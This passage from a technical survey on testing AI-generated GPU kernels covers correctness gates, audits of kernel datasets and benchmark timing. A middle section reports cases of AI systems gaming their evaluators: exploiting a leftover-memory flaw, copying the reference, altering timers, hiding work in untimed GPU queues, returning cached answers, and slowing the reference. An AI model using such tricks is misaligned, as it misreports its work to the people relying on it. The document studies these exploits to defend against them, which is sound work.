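Four of Shah and Shrestha's gates deal with rounding. One repeats the comparison in fp32, fp16 and bf16 to catch kernels that work in only one format. Another uses fp16 inputs to check whether the kernel keeps its running total in fp32. It catches totals that stop growing, like the sum of ones that got stuck at 2,048. This check works only for sums of 2,048 terms or more, so a tester who uses short rows would miss the bug.

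The other two rounding gates test the order of additions. The first checks that a reordered sum stays within the √N limit. The second uses an input designed to produce a large error if the kernel adds in a bad order, for example by losing many small numbers when it adds them to a huge one.

To test exceptional values, a gate places NaNs and infinities of both signs at known positions in the input. The kernel passes only if the NaNs and infinities in its output match the reference's in position and sign. This exact comparison avoids the false alarms in Sarkar's study because it doesn't count a NaN as an error when the reference also returns one. It also catches kernels that replace a NaN with an ordinary number, as kernels using fmaxf do.

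A related gate uses subnormal numbers, the nonzero values closest to zero that a format can hold. Many kernels deliberately round them to zero for speed. A mismatch with the reference may therefore come from a different convention rather than a bug, so the contract has to specify which convention applies.

### Repeated runs and shared buffers

The next gate runs the kernel five times on the same input and requires the outputs to match byte for byte. This can catch thread races and sums whose order changes from run to run. But if a race changes the result only once in a thousand runs, the gate has about a 0.5% chance of detecting it.

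The same gate catches kernels that return the same piece of memory on every call. A test can keep the first result, call the kernel again with different inputs, and check that the first result has not changed. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel with this fault and attribute its recorded 4.04x speedup to the fault.

A kernel can also damage its inputs. Li and colleagues found a published replacement for a ReLU operation that wrote its results over the original data. Overwriting has no effect on positive inputs, since ReLU leaves them unchanged. When the input had both positive and negative values, the output would still have looked correct, but the comparison flagged 805 million of the input's 1.6 billion values as changed after the call.

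### Gradients and hardware limits

Training needs gradients, which describe how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A kernel can return correct outputs but wrong gradients, and the model will train badly without any error message. The gradient gate compares the kernel's gradient with a slope measured by moving the input slightly in each direction. For x² at x = 3, using inputs of 3.01 and 2.99 gives a slope of (9.0601 − 8.9401) / 0.02 = 6, which is the correct gradient.

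The last two gates concern the hardware. One checks that the output is on the same device as the input, which catches kernels that silently move data elsewhere. The other checks whether the compiled kernel requires more registers, shared memory or other resources than the chip has.

Comparing the resources a kernel requests with the chip's limits is more reliable than searching for a known error message. The bug report about the Mamba-3 kernel mentions a compiler error code. When Shah and Shrestha reproduced the problem, the kernel again requested too much on-chip memory, but the error code never appeared, so a test that searched the log for it would have missed the bug.

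Shah and Shrestha also wrote 19 broken kernels to test the gates. One returns its input, and another works for only one shape. The gates reject all 19 and accept the correct reference.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha then ran the gates on Dr. Kernel, a public collection of training examples for models that write kernels. Each example ends in a Triton kernel meant to replace a PyTorch module. They selected 3,134 kernels from seven types of operation, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. They kept only those that had a recorded speedup and took floating-point inputs, and dropped any that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, which left 2,638.

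Two of the twelve gates did not apply, because the kernels do not calculate gradients and the collection has no data on their hardware use. Each percentage in the table is a share of the kernels on which that gate could run.

| Gate | Kernels that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities | 868 | 34.2% |
| Varied and extreme values | 608 | 23.6% |
| Other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Running total in fp32 | 352 | 13.8% |
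| Reordered sums | 351 | 13.7% |
| Other number formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Subnormal numbers | 238 | 9.3% |
| Input that punishes a bad order | 136 | 5.3% |
| Repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Same device | 45 | 1.8% |

In total, 62.1% of the kernels had at least one violation. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on the finding that 39.5% failed in ways that do not depend on a numerical tolerance. These kernels lost a NaN or infinity, gave different results on repeated runs, reused their output memory, crashed, or did not run.

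Without the rule that a kernel must pass on NaNs and infinities, the second figure falls from 39.5% to 8.7% (229 kernels). The share of kernels with any violation falls less, from 62.1% to 42.9%. A team whose program guarantees finite inputs should use the lower figures.

Shah and Shrestha also ran KernelBench's original test on the same kernels:

| | Accepted by the gates | Rejected by the gates |
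|---|---|---|
| Accepted by KernelBench's test | 985 | 1,487 |
| Rejected by KernelBench's test | 14 | 152 |

With the stricter fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴, KernelBench's test still accepted 1,263 kernels that the gates rejected, so tightening the tolerance alone removes only a small part of the difference between their results.

A test that was merely stricter would also disagree in only one direction, so the split of 1,487 against 14 does not support Shah and Shrestha's claim that their gates are more than just stricter. Better evidence for the claim is that 958 of the 1,487 kernels failed a check that involves no tolerance, although many of these failures are again lost NaNs.

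### How far to trust the audit

Shah and Shrestha offer four defenses against the objection that their gates reject good kernels.

They first ran the gates on seven of their own kernels, whose correctness they had checked separately. All seven passed every gate that applied. This is reassuring for most gates, but less so for the tolerances, which they had set using six of the seven kernels, and for the shape gate, which applied to only one. Running the gates also exposed a missing input check in one kernel, which they then fixed.

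They also added errors of known size to correct results to see how large an error had to be for the gates to catch it. The limit for varied values was 147 times larger than the error of a correct kernel and 57 times smaller than the error of a wrong one. The other gates they tested this way also had wide margins, except the one with the specially built sum. Its limit was only 1.2 times smaller than a real error, so it can easily miss one.

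For the third defense, they compared their version of KernelBench's test with the benchmark's own code on 1,030 kernels, and the verdicts agreed for 98.5%. This confirms that they reproduced the standard test correctly, but not that the gates are right.

The most informative evidence in the gates' defense is a manual review of 31 kernels that they rejected but KernelBench's test had accepted. Sixteen were clearly broken, and eight were wrong only under a strict tolerance. The remaining seven were out of scope, for example because the kernel took no input that the gates could alter. Shah and Shrestha chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions can't be applied to all 1,487, but they are a good reason not to count every rejection as a broken kernel.

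The sample is also limited because it consists of training examples for a model, not kernels that a company runs in production. The collection does not record whether a kernel is correct, so "accepted" only means that a pipeline had measured a speedup. One kernel had a recorded speedup even though the researchers' program could not read its output. Results also differ by operation. For sums and similar reductions, 59.1% failed in ways that did not involve a tolerance, compared with 26.2% for softmax.

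The finding also held on an older version of PyTorch, where 68.6% of a smaller sample had a violation. The evidence is weaker for kernels written directly in CUDA. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 such kernels from an archive published by Sakana AI. All failed at first because they support only fp32. Without the precision gates, 43 (20.2%) still failed, and 37 of these could not handle other shapes. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs at its normal shape.

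Biberstein and colleagues found more serious problems in that archive's harder tasks, which combine several operations. They used a symbolic checker, which is closer to proof than to testing. It found bugs in 600 (8.6%) of the 6,988 kernels that had passed the usual comparison with a reference. The true share may well be higher, since the checker ran out of time or lacked a needed feature on 3,047 others.

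### What KernelMutate adds

*KernelMutate* covers three public collections of CUDA kernels, including Sakana AI's. Li and colleagues first planted 1,646 small faults in 90 accepted kernels to learn which inputs expose which kinds of fault. They then built two test plans with up to 32 calls per kernel. One is a fixed list of unusual values, number formats and settings, while in the other the tests depend on the kernel's source code.

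| Tests | Kernels rejected, out of 838 |
|---|---|
| 5 random inputs | 177 |
| 32 random inputs | 179 |
| 32 inputs with varied distributions | 289 |
| 32 inputs with boundary values | 309 |
| 8 inputs in fp16 and bf16 | 682 |
| Either of the two test plans | 692 |

The jump to 682 is less alarming than it looks. Of the 548 kernels that had passed on five random inputs, the broader tests found a problem in 498. For 362 of these, the problem appeared only in fp16 or bf16, formats that their publishers had mostly never promised to support. All but three of those 362 kernels refused to run, and a good contract requires a kernel to clearly refuse unsupported inputs.

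The more useful count is the 136 kernels, about a quarter of the 548, that failed in fp32, the format they were written for. Even some of these failures are debatable, because in 95 of the kernels the only symptom was a difference larger than the tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and Li and colleagues did not determine the cause of every difference. The other 41 had a NaN or infinity in the wrong place, some in addition to a numerical error.

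The plan guided by source code needed 26% less testing time than the fixed list and rejected the same 692 kernels. But for 16 kernels it found only that they would not run in low precision, and missed an fp32 failure that the fixed list had found. Simple boundary tests combined with low-precision tests also rejected those 692. The study is therefore good evidence for varying the inputs, but not for choosing them by reading the code.

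### Race and memory checkers

A race or a stray memory access can leave the output correct in every test. Some tools therefore watch how a kernel uses memory instead of comparing results. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* combines four of them:

- memcheck reports accesses outside an array or at misaligned addresses.
- racecheck reports possible races in shared memory.
- initcheck reports reads of global memory that nothing has written yet.
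- synccheck reports incorrect use of barriers and similar instructions.

Biberstein and colleagues ran the suite on the 600 buggy kernels from the Sakana AI archive:

| Bug | Kernels | Flagged by Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Races and misused barriers | 220 | 220 |
| Faulty direct exchange of values between threads | 73 | 14 |
| Access outside an array, wrong shape or layout | 56 | 56 |
| Access outside an array, off by one | 11 | 1 |
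| Read of unwritten shared memory | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |

Most of the gaps have simple explanations. An off-by-one access often lands in memory that belongs to the same program. According to NVIDIA's product page, initcheck covers only global memory, so it cannot detect unwritten shared memory. A wrong formula breaks no memory rule. The suite is useful alongside tests that compare outputs, but it cannot replace them.

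Compute Sanitizer also seems to catch less in production code. *Racer* (2026), a study of 2,408 kernels from 41 GitHub repositories, reports 82 real bugs, while Compute Sanitizer detected 18.

Race checkers tend to either miss races or raise false alarms. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (Nayak, Ghosh and Basu, 2026) compared several of them on 22 programs with 15 known races. iGUARD, which checks a program while it runs, raised no false alarms but missed nine races because they did not occur during the test. It also slowed programs by up to 60 times. GPUVerify and FaialAA analyze a kernel's source code without running it. False alarms made up 35 of GPUVerify's 44 reports and 16 of FaialAA's 21.

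Many of these false alarms concern situations that cannot arise. For example, one kernel copies the upper half of a matrix to the lower half, which is safe if the matrix is square. The CPU program checks that it is square before launching the kernel. GPUVerify analyzes only the kernel, so it reports a race for a matrix with 32 rows and one column.

Nayak and colleagues built a tool, HGRD, that also reads the CPU program, and it found all 15 races with no false alarms. Twelve of the 22 programs contain the kind of information HGRD uses, so its advantage may be smaller on other programs. NVIDIA's release notes also list fixes for both false alarms and missed races in its racecheck tool, so an engineer should examine a race report before rejecting a kernel because of it.

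Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, avoid most false alarms by reporting a problem only if the result changes. Their tool works on the compiled kernel, in three steps:

1. It counts the kernel's memory accesses.
2. It records a sample of them and looks for pairs of threads that use the same memory, with at least one of them writing.
3. It delays some of these accesses and compares the results, byte for byte, with those of an undisturbed run.

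The delays change which thread arrives first, so a rare race is much more likely to show. Of 100 AI-generated kernels, 41 had no such pairs and needed no further testing. The median test took 88 seconds. In three very large kernels that each run a whole model in one launch, the tool found four previously unreported problems, at least two of which were clear bugs.

This method can still reject a correct kernel that is allowed to add numbers in a varying order. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues consider this rare because only one of their 100 kernels used the kind of addition that causes it.

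### What a pass is worth after many attempts

An optimizer keeps generating candidates until one passes, and this affects how much a pass means. Let r be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and q the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the system accepts the first candidate that passes, that candidate is wrong with probability

q / (q + r)

Suppose 0.1% of attempts are correct (r) and the validator passes 1% of wrong kernels (q). Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are correct and about 1,000 are wrong but pass, so about 91% of the accepted kernels (1,000 of 1,100) are wrong.

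The share of accepted kernels that are wrong does not depend on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the system finds a kernel to accept 67% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does, but 91% of the accepted kernels are wrong in both cases.

| | r | q | Accepted kernels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Hard task | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| Hard task, tests catch 90% of the wrong kernels that passed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
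| Hard task, tests catch 99% of them | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and the formula assumes they stay the same across attempts. A search that learns from earlier passes could increase q if it builds on a wrong kernel. Still, the same validator can be adequate for an easy task and nearly useless for a hard one. On the hard task in the table, additional tests must catch more than 90% of the wrong kernels that now pass before an accepted kernel is more likely to be right than wrong.

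## Detecting candidates that pass without doing the work

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that translated PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and then tried to speed them up. The company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's (Import AI newsletter, 2025). The results page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) listed speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

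Outsiders soon tested the published kernels, and a Twitter user, main_horse, helped show that the system had cheated. Lange and colleagues report that it had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. This may have been the leftover-memory problem described earlier. Sakana apologized and said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark, according to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

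In September 2025 the company published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The paper includes kernels that pass KernelBench's check with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Veit reports that the average speedup over 200 tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times in this follow-up analysis.

A few false results can cause such a drop, because a fake speedup has no upper limit. Suppose 99 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the reference and one falsely appears to be 150 times as fast. The average is then 3.0, while the median is still 1.5. Sakana's median over all 250 tasks was only 1.34.

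Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended work. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) reports that this happened often when a small model was trained to write kernels. The model submitted copies of the PyTorch reference. When a model cannot write a correct kernel, such copies are the only candidates that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. A stronger model did this less, but on tasks that combine several operations, it rewrote the simple ones and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch.

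### Exploits in 589 rejected submissions

The most detailed count of exploits comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks drawn from 124 AI models. The researchers ran their own optimization agents on it, and their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
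|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
| Altering the timer or other test functions | 134 | 3.3% | Checking before and after the run that the functions are still the originals |
| Moving work to a GPU queue that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% | Banning extra queues and waiting for all work to finish |
| Returning stored answers | 67 | 1.6% | Copying the inputs to new memory addresses for every run |
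| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Counting threads, repeating random tests, having a language model review the code |

(The last row is the remainder, assuming that the researchers counted each submission once.)

About half of the rejected submissions manipulated the measurement by altering timers, hiding work or storing answers. Output tests alone often cannot detect this. For example, a kernel that does its work in an unrecorded queue can still return a correct matrix.

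A kernel that stores its answer and returns it on later runs can appear much faster than it is. The NVIDIA program measures each kernel over 50 runs per trial. Suppose the real calculation takes 1 millisecond and returning a stored result takes 0.01 milliseconds. A kernel that calculates once and then repeats the answer 49 times averages 0.03 milliseconds, so it appears to be about 34 times as fast as it is. Using new input values for every run prevents this, provided that the validator also checks the outputs of the timed runs. Lin and colleagues describe one case in which the calculation ran only while the program was recording a sequence of GPU commands. The timed replays of that sequence did no work, but the correct result was already in memory.

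Using lower precision is less clearly a violation. Lin and colleagues allow it if the input and output formats stay the same and the result meets a tight tolerance. Whether a 16-bit calculation is a shortcut or a sensible optimization therefore depends on the contract, and the agent should be given the rule in advance.

Some submissions stored ready-made machine code as text, which a reviewer of the source code cannot read. A simple countermeasure is to reject any candidate that the validator cannot build from readable source.

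The ban on extra queues also excludes some legitimate optimizations. Lin and colleagues accept this exclusion because large language-model kernels usually gain little from such optimizations. The 14.5% is only the share they caught. They do not report how many exploits their checks missed or how many honest submissions the checks rejected.

Sometimes a flaw in the task lets a candidate pass without doing the work. KernelBench has a task whose correct answer is always zero, so a candidate that returns only zeros passes every comparison of outputs, however strict the tolerance. Before releasing its own benchmark, the NVIDIA team ran its optimizer on every proposed task and removed those in which an ambiguous description allowed a large speedup without a better kernel.

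### Right output, own implementation, honest timing

KernelAudit, whose method for setting tolerances appeared earlier, mainly tests validators. Li and colleagues set three requirements for each candidate. Its output must match the reference on valid inputs, it must do the core work itself if the task requires a custom kernel, and the measured time must cover all the work. A candidate fails if the evidence shows that it violates any requirement, passes if the evidence shows that it meets all three, and otherwise stays undecided.

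The second obligation is hard to check because library calls can be legitimate. A task may require a custom matrix multiplication but allow a library routine for a small addition at the end. KernelAudit identifies library calls that seem to do a large part of the work the candidate must do itself, replaces their results with random noise, and runs the candidate again. If the final output changes, the candidate depended on those calls. A separate check records what runs on the GPU and compares it with a list of 23,666 kernel names from two NVIDIA libraries.

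Li and colleagues applied the audit to 716 candidates from seven collections, including 60 that they had built to break the rule. The audit passed 172, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. They compared these verdicts with those of six validators: the ones from KernelBench, CUDA-Agent, KernelGYM, robust-kbench, DeepReinforce and MusaCoder. They had to reconstruct the last two from published descriptions. Of the candidates that a validator accepted and the audit could decide, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator. The validators also rejected 9 to 21 of the 172 candidates that the audit passed, a false-reject rate of 5.2% to 12.2%.

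The first figure does not mean that more than half of the accepted kernels give wrong answers. The table shows why candidates failed in the two main collections of AI-generated CUDA kernels. A candidate can fail for more than one reason.

| Among accepted candidates that the audit could decide | Range across the six validators |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit | 56.1–70.8% |
| Evidence of forbidden library use | 51.9–67.5% |
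| Evidence of wrong output | 4.0–10.1% |
| Evidence of dishonest timing | 0% |
| Faulty according to human reviewers (estimate) | 44.2–51.6% |

Most failures come from a rule against library use that Li and colleagues added. The original prompts for these collections had no general ban. A team that only wants a correct and faster service may not mind if a kernel calls NVIDIA's matrix routine, so 4% to 10% is the more relevant range for that team. The rule matters to a team that wants to know whether the AI system really wrote a better kernel, or that uses the scores to train the next model.

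One handwritten kernel shows how much the verdict depends on the contract. It passed every output test, but NVIDIA library code accounted for 99.6% of the GPU time. All six validators accepted it, but it failed the audit. Two human reviewers considered it clean because it was openly described as leaving the matrix multiplications unchanged.

The reviewers judged a sample of 120 candidates without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third person settled their 29 disagreements. By their standard, the audit caught an estimated 96% of the faulty candidates on which it reached a verdict, but it passed only 63% of the clean ones. It is therefore too strict for teams that allow declared library calls.

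The audit's count of zero cases of dishonest timing is weak evidence that none occurred. When Li and colleagues tested their checks on deliberate violations, the checks caught both altered timers but missed the one case of work in a hidden queue. The audit also covered mostly published collections, while NVIDIA counted raw submissions from a running search. A team that builds its own optimizer should expect numbers closer to NVIDIA's.

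Testing a validator on deliberate violations can also make it look better than it is. MusaCoder's validator, which searches the source code for forbidden calls, accepted only one of the 56 purpose-built candidates that failed the audit. But it accepted 166 of the 338 candidates that failed the audit in five collections of ordinary candidates.

### Fewer bad kernels, but also fewer good ones

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a validator chooses which kernel to use. They took 232 tasks with five candidates each and, for each of the six validators, selected the first candidate it accepted. For KernelAudit, they selected the fastest eligible candidate with a reliable timing, or the first eligible one if none had a reliable timing. Human reviewers then judged the selected kernels, counting undeclared library use as unsafe, so "unsafe" does not always mean a wrong answer.

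| Validator | Tasks with a selected kernel, out of 232 | Unsafe selections |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 93 | 14 (15.1%) |
| MusaCoder | 167 | 50 (29.9%) |
| DeepReinforce | 171 | 52 (30.4%) |
| KernelGYM | 210 | 73 (34.8%) |
| KernelBench | 183 | 64 (35.0%) |
| robust-kbench | 173 | 70 (40.5%) |
| KernelAudit | 62 | 1 or 2 (1.6–3.2%) |

KernelAudit has a range because one of the kernels it selected had not been reviewed. Its unsafe share is far lower than the others', but it selected a kernel for only 26.7% of tasks because no candidate for the remaining tasks had enough evidence to pass.

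Switching from CUDA-Agent's validator to KernelAudit is worthwhile if an unsafe kernel does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a clean one does good. CUDA-Agent's validator selected 79 clean kernels and 14 unsafe ones, while KernelAudit selected 60 or 61 clean ones and one or two unsafe ones, so switching loses 18 or 19 clean kernels and avoids 12 or 13 unsafe ones. For the other five validators, a factor of 1.2 is enough. In production, a silently wrong kernel probably does much more harm than either threshold requires, since a task without a new kernel keeps its old one.

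This calculation assumes that every clean kernel is useful, but only six tasks received a clean kernel with a reliable speedup. The experiment also reused saved results, mostly from older tests that lacked some of the current checks, so the error rate in live use could differ.

Choosing the fastest accepted candidate instead of the first changed the share of unsafe selections by only 0.8 percentage points on average. This seems to contradict the argument that picking the fastest candidate favours wrong ones, but many candidates had no reliable timing and each task had only five candidates. A search over thousands of candidates would be a better test of the argument.

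### Scores that the optimizer never sees

Another way to detect reward hacking is to compare the score the optimizer is trying to improve with one it cannot see. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) did this for 43 kernel tasks in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then trained a complete model with the kernel and measured the training speed. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster on its own but training failed or did not speed up.

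By this definition, 73.8% of the optimizations were reward hacking. Without any countermeasure, the rates for the three models tested ranged from 70.5% to 84.0%.

However, this definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include legitimate optimizations. Suppose a kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes 1% of the training time. Training then takes 0.5% less time, which measurement noise can easily hide. The kernel would count as reward hacking although the agent did exactly what it was asked to do. The 73.8% is better read as the share of optimizations whose visible gain did not carry over to training.

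Longer searches mostly produced improvements that existed only in the visible score. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps, it did so by 57.8 points.

The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of cheating, with mixed results:

| When the agent reviewed its work | Reward hacking on kernel tasks |
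|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% |
| After each large improvement | 59.1% |

Part of the difference may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why 15% should work when 10% and 20% both fail. On a second benchmark, reviewing each large improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-review therefore cannot replace a hidden test.

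Using hidden scores for selection may work better. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. They kept a rewrite only if it scored better on data that the rewritten agent had never seen. Over eight days, this produced seven accepted versions. On kernel tasks that had played no part in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that human engineers had developed. This is promising, but it comes from a single run, and about a third of the results were still reward hacking.

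A hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If an optimizer gets a pass or fail result after every attempt, it gradually learns what the test contains, even if it never sees the inputs. Choosing the best of 100 versions by their scores on the hidden test also favours versions that scored well by luck. A team should therefore keep a final set of tests that it uses only once, on the candidate it intends to deploy.

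The hidden tests should also differ in kind from the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and the hidden tests combine them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. For kernels, good hidden tests use new shapes, longer sequences of calls, and other operations before and after the kernel.

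### Attacking the validator before the optimizer does

A team can also search for loopholes before it starts optimizing. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate this with three roles:

1. A hacker, which is a language model, tries to pass the validator without doing the task.
2. A fixer, also a language model, changes the validator to block the exploit that the hacker found.
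3. A solver submits an honest solution. If the new validator rejects it, the program undoes the change.

The cycle repeats until the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. The hacker may read the validator's source code, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger model might discover later. Speedup is the reference's time divided by the candidate's, so in one case the hacker slowed down the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

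Zhong and colleagues tested the hardened validator on one KernelBench task, since all the tasks they hardened use the same validator. A model stronger than the hacker wrote 133 attacks based on publicly known exploits. The original validator accepted 62% of them, and the hardened one accepted none. For attacks that the same model wrote without hints, the acceptance rate fell from 76% to 0%.

The result has two limits. The researchers generated the attacks once and ran them against every version of the validator, so the attacker could not adapt to the new defences. They also counted an attack as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12 times, so a fake speedup of 3 times, which an engineer would be more likely to believe, did not count.

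At first, the hardened validator also rejected every honest solution in the test. The fixer had blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom CUDA code. Nobody noticed because the researchers, to save time, had used a fixed reference solution as the solver, and that solution did not use the function. After they relaxed two of the defences, the validator accepted 98% of one model's honest solutions and 92% of another's, and still stopped all the attacks. To catch overly strict defences, the solver should submit several honest kernels written in different ways.

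The validator also did not improve steadily. With the same relaxation, the second-round version let through 2% of the unhinted attacks, but the fifth-round version let through 61%. A team should keep every known exploit as a test and run them all, along with the honest kernels, whenever it changes the validator.

The method worked less well on a more varied benchmark of 77 command-line tasks. Successful attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of accepted honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%.

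### Setting up a validator

The candidate should run in a separate process from the reference, the expected outputs and the code that decides the verdict. In a shared Python process, a candidate can change the timer, slow down the reference or find the expected output. The parent process can also check the reported time by timing many calls itself. If a kernel supposedly takes 0.01 milliseconds, 1,000 calls should take about 10 milliseconds plus some overhead, so a total of two seconds means something is wrong. Isolation broke some legitimate kernels in the hacker–fixer study, so the team should try it on known-good kernels first.

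The validator should generate its inputs from an unpredictable random seed, and only after the candidate is final. It should run the candidate before the reference, or fill the output memory with NaNs before running the candidate, so that leftover results cannot pass as the candidate's output.

The optimizer must not be able to edit the validator, the tolerances, the task description or the recorded scores. The simplest arrangement is a service that receives source code and returns a verdict, along with the feedback the optimizer needs to improve, such as compiler errors and results on the visible tests. A good validator should also withstand an attacker who has read its code, because an agent can guess much of how a validator works even if the code is secret.

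Very large speedups need an explanation before anyone trusts them. Suppose 5% of accepted candidates use an exploit, and half of those show a speedup above 10x, while only one in 1,000 legitimate candidates does. Out of 10,000 accepted candidates, about 250 that use an exploit and 10 legitimate ones exceed 10x, so 96% of these results are false. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever legitimate speedups of that size are rare.

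Some large speedups are real. Lange and colleagues report a speedup of at least 50 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has nonzero numbers only on its diagonal. This multiplication only rescales the rows of the other matrix, so with 4,096 rows, a general matrix multiplication does 4,096 times as many multiplications as necessary. An engineer can check an explanation like this in minutes. A result that beats the hardware's theoretical speed limit cannot have a valid explanation unless the limit is wrong.

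In the invented example, the other 250 dishonest candidates report ordinary speedups, so a check for large gains misses them. Hidden tests can miss such candidates too. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found six confirmed exploits among 453 kernels that had passed its hidden tests and seemed faster than PyTorch. So a candidate that claims a 5% gain should go through the same isolation and input checks, and a person should still read the code of the candidate the team wants to deploy.

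## Measuring whether the change is faster in real use

A claimed gain of 5% can be entirely measurement error, because a GPU that sets its own clock speed adjusts it to temperature and power draw. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) puts the typical variation at 5–15% between runs that are minutes or hours apart. The error can favour a new kernel that does less arithmetic, because it draws less power and the GPU may then run it at a higher clock speed.

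### Timing two kernels

The following procedure compares an old and a new kernel on one GPU:

1. Reserve the GPU so that no other program uses it during timing.
2. Lock the clock at a speed that the GPU can sustain under load.
3. Run both kernels without timing them until their speed is stable (warm-up).
4. Before each timed run, clear the GPU's L2 cache and supply fresh inputs.
5. Have the GPU record a timestamp before and after the kernel, and wait for it to finish before reading them.
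6. Alternate between old and new, and vary which one goes first.
7. Repeat everything in several separate sessions and report the median and the spread.
8. Run the same procedure with the old kernel in both roles.

Timing a kernel while another job is using the GPU can cause huge errors. In *What Irregularity Costs*, Korolev (2026) compared versions of a 3D-reconstruction kernel in three programming languages. One version took 0.044 milliseconds, but appeared to take 4.455 milliseconds when another job was using the GPU. The GPU need not be reserved for the whole test. In a typical workload described in *KREX* (2026), an agent needed 2.6 seconds to test a candidate, and the timed loop took only 0.22 seconds of that. The rest was mostly start-up and compilation, which do not need the GPU.

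Warm-up runs matter because the first call often includes one-time work. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first call of a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds and the second took 22.4, because the first had to load NVIDIA's library. With a fast kernel, a fixed number of warm-up runs may end too soon, so *KernelFoundry* (2026) requires at least ten runs and at least one second of warm-up.

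If the cache isn't cleared between runs, the second run's inputs may already be on the chip, although in a real model other kernels would usually have displaced them. Lin and colleagues clear the cache by overwriting 256 megabytes of GPU memory before each run. They also lock the clock of their B200 GPUs at 1,500 MHz. If the production GPUs run without a clock lock, the team should repeat the final comparison without one, since a kernel that draws less power then has a real advantage.

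Very short kernels are hard to time because the CPU takes a while to detect that the GPU has finished. This delay was about 130 microseconds in Korolev's tests, so Korolev timed several launches together and divided the total by their number. *Xe-Forge* (2026) describes running a dummy matrix multiplication to keep the GPU busy while the CPU queues the timestamps. Launch overhead can also hide real differences between kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* therefore enlarged dozens of tasks that had taken only microseconds, including the ReLU task, which went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. But if production uses tiny inputs, launch overhead affects real speed and belongs in the measurement.

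Alternating the kernels protects against slow changes in the machine. In one of Korolev's sessions, the clock speed rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If one kernel had run only at the start and an identical one only at the end, the second could have looked 1.8 times as fast. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) reports that memory reads also drifted, by 43%, as the GPU's memory system warmed up during an ordered series of tests. Running the tests in random order kept this drift from looking like an effect of matrix size.

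### Comparing the old kernel with itself

The last step of the procedure is to measure the noise. If two sets of runs of the same kernel differ by 3%, a 2% gain for a new kernel is weak evidence that it is faster.

*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) reports measurements from a competition to optimize three kernels on a shared AI accelerator. Runs of the same program, minutes apart, typically differed by 0.5% for one kernel, 0.8% for another and 8.5% for the third.

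Before accepting a change, Chun's system ran the old and new versions in up to 11 pairs, in alternating order, and calculated the gain in each pair. It accepted the change only if the average gain divided by its standard error was at least 1.64. For example, if the average gain over 11 pairs is 1% and the standard deviation of the gains across pairs is 1.5%, the standard error is 1.5% / √11 = 0.45%. The result is 1% / 0.45% = 2.2, so the change passes.

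A threshold of 1.64 should let through 5% of changes that bring no gain, but Chun estimates that 7–9% get through, because so few pairs give only a rough measure of the noise. The usual statistical correction raises the threshold to 1.81 for 11 pairs and 2.13 for five. Chun's system also required a gain of at least 0.5%, which is sensible because a team that tests hundreds of changes will see many pass by luck.

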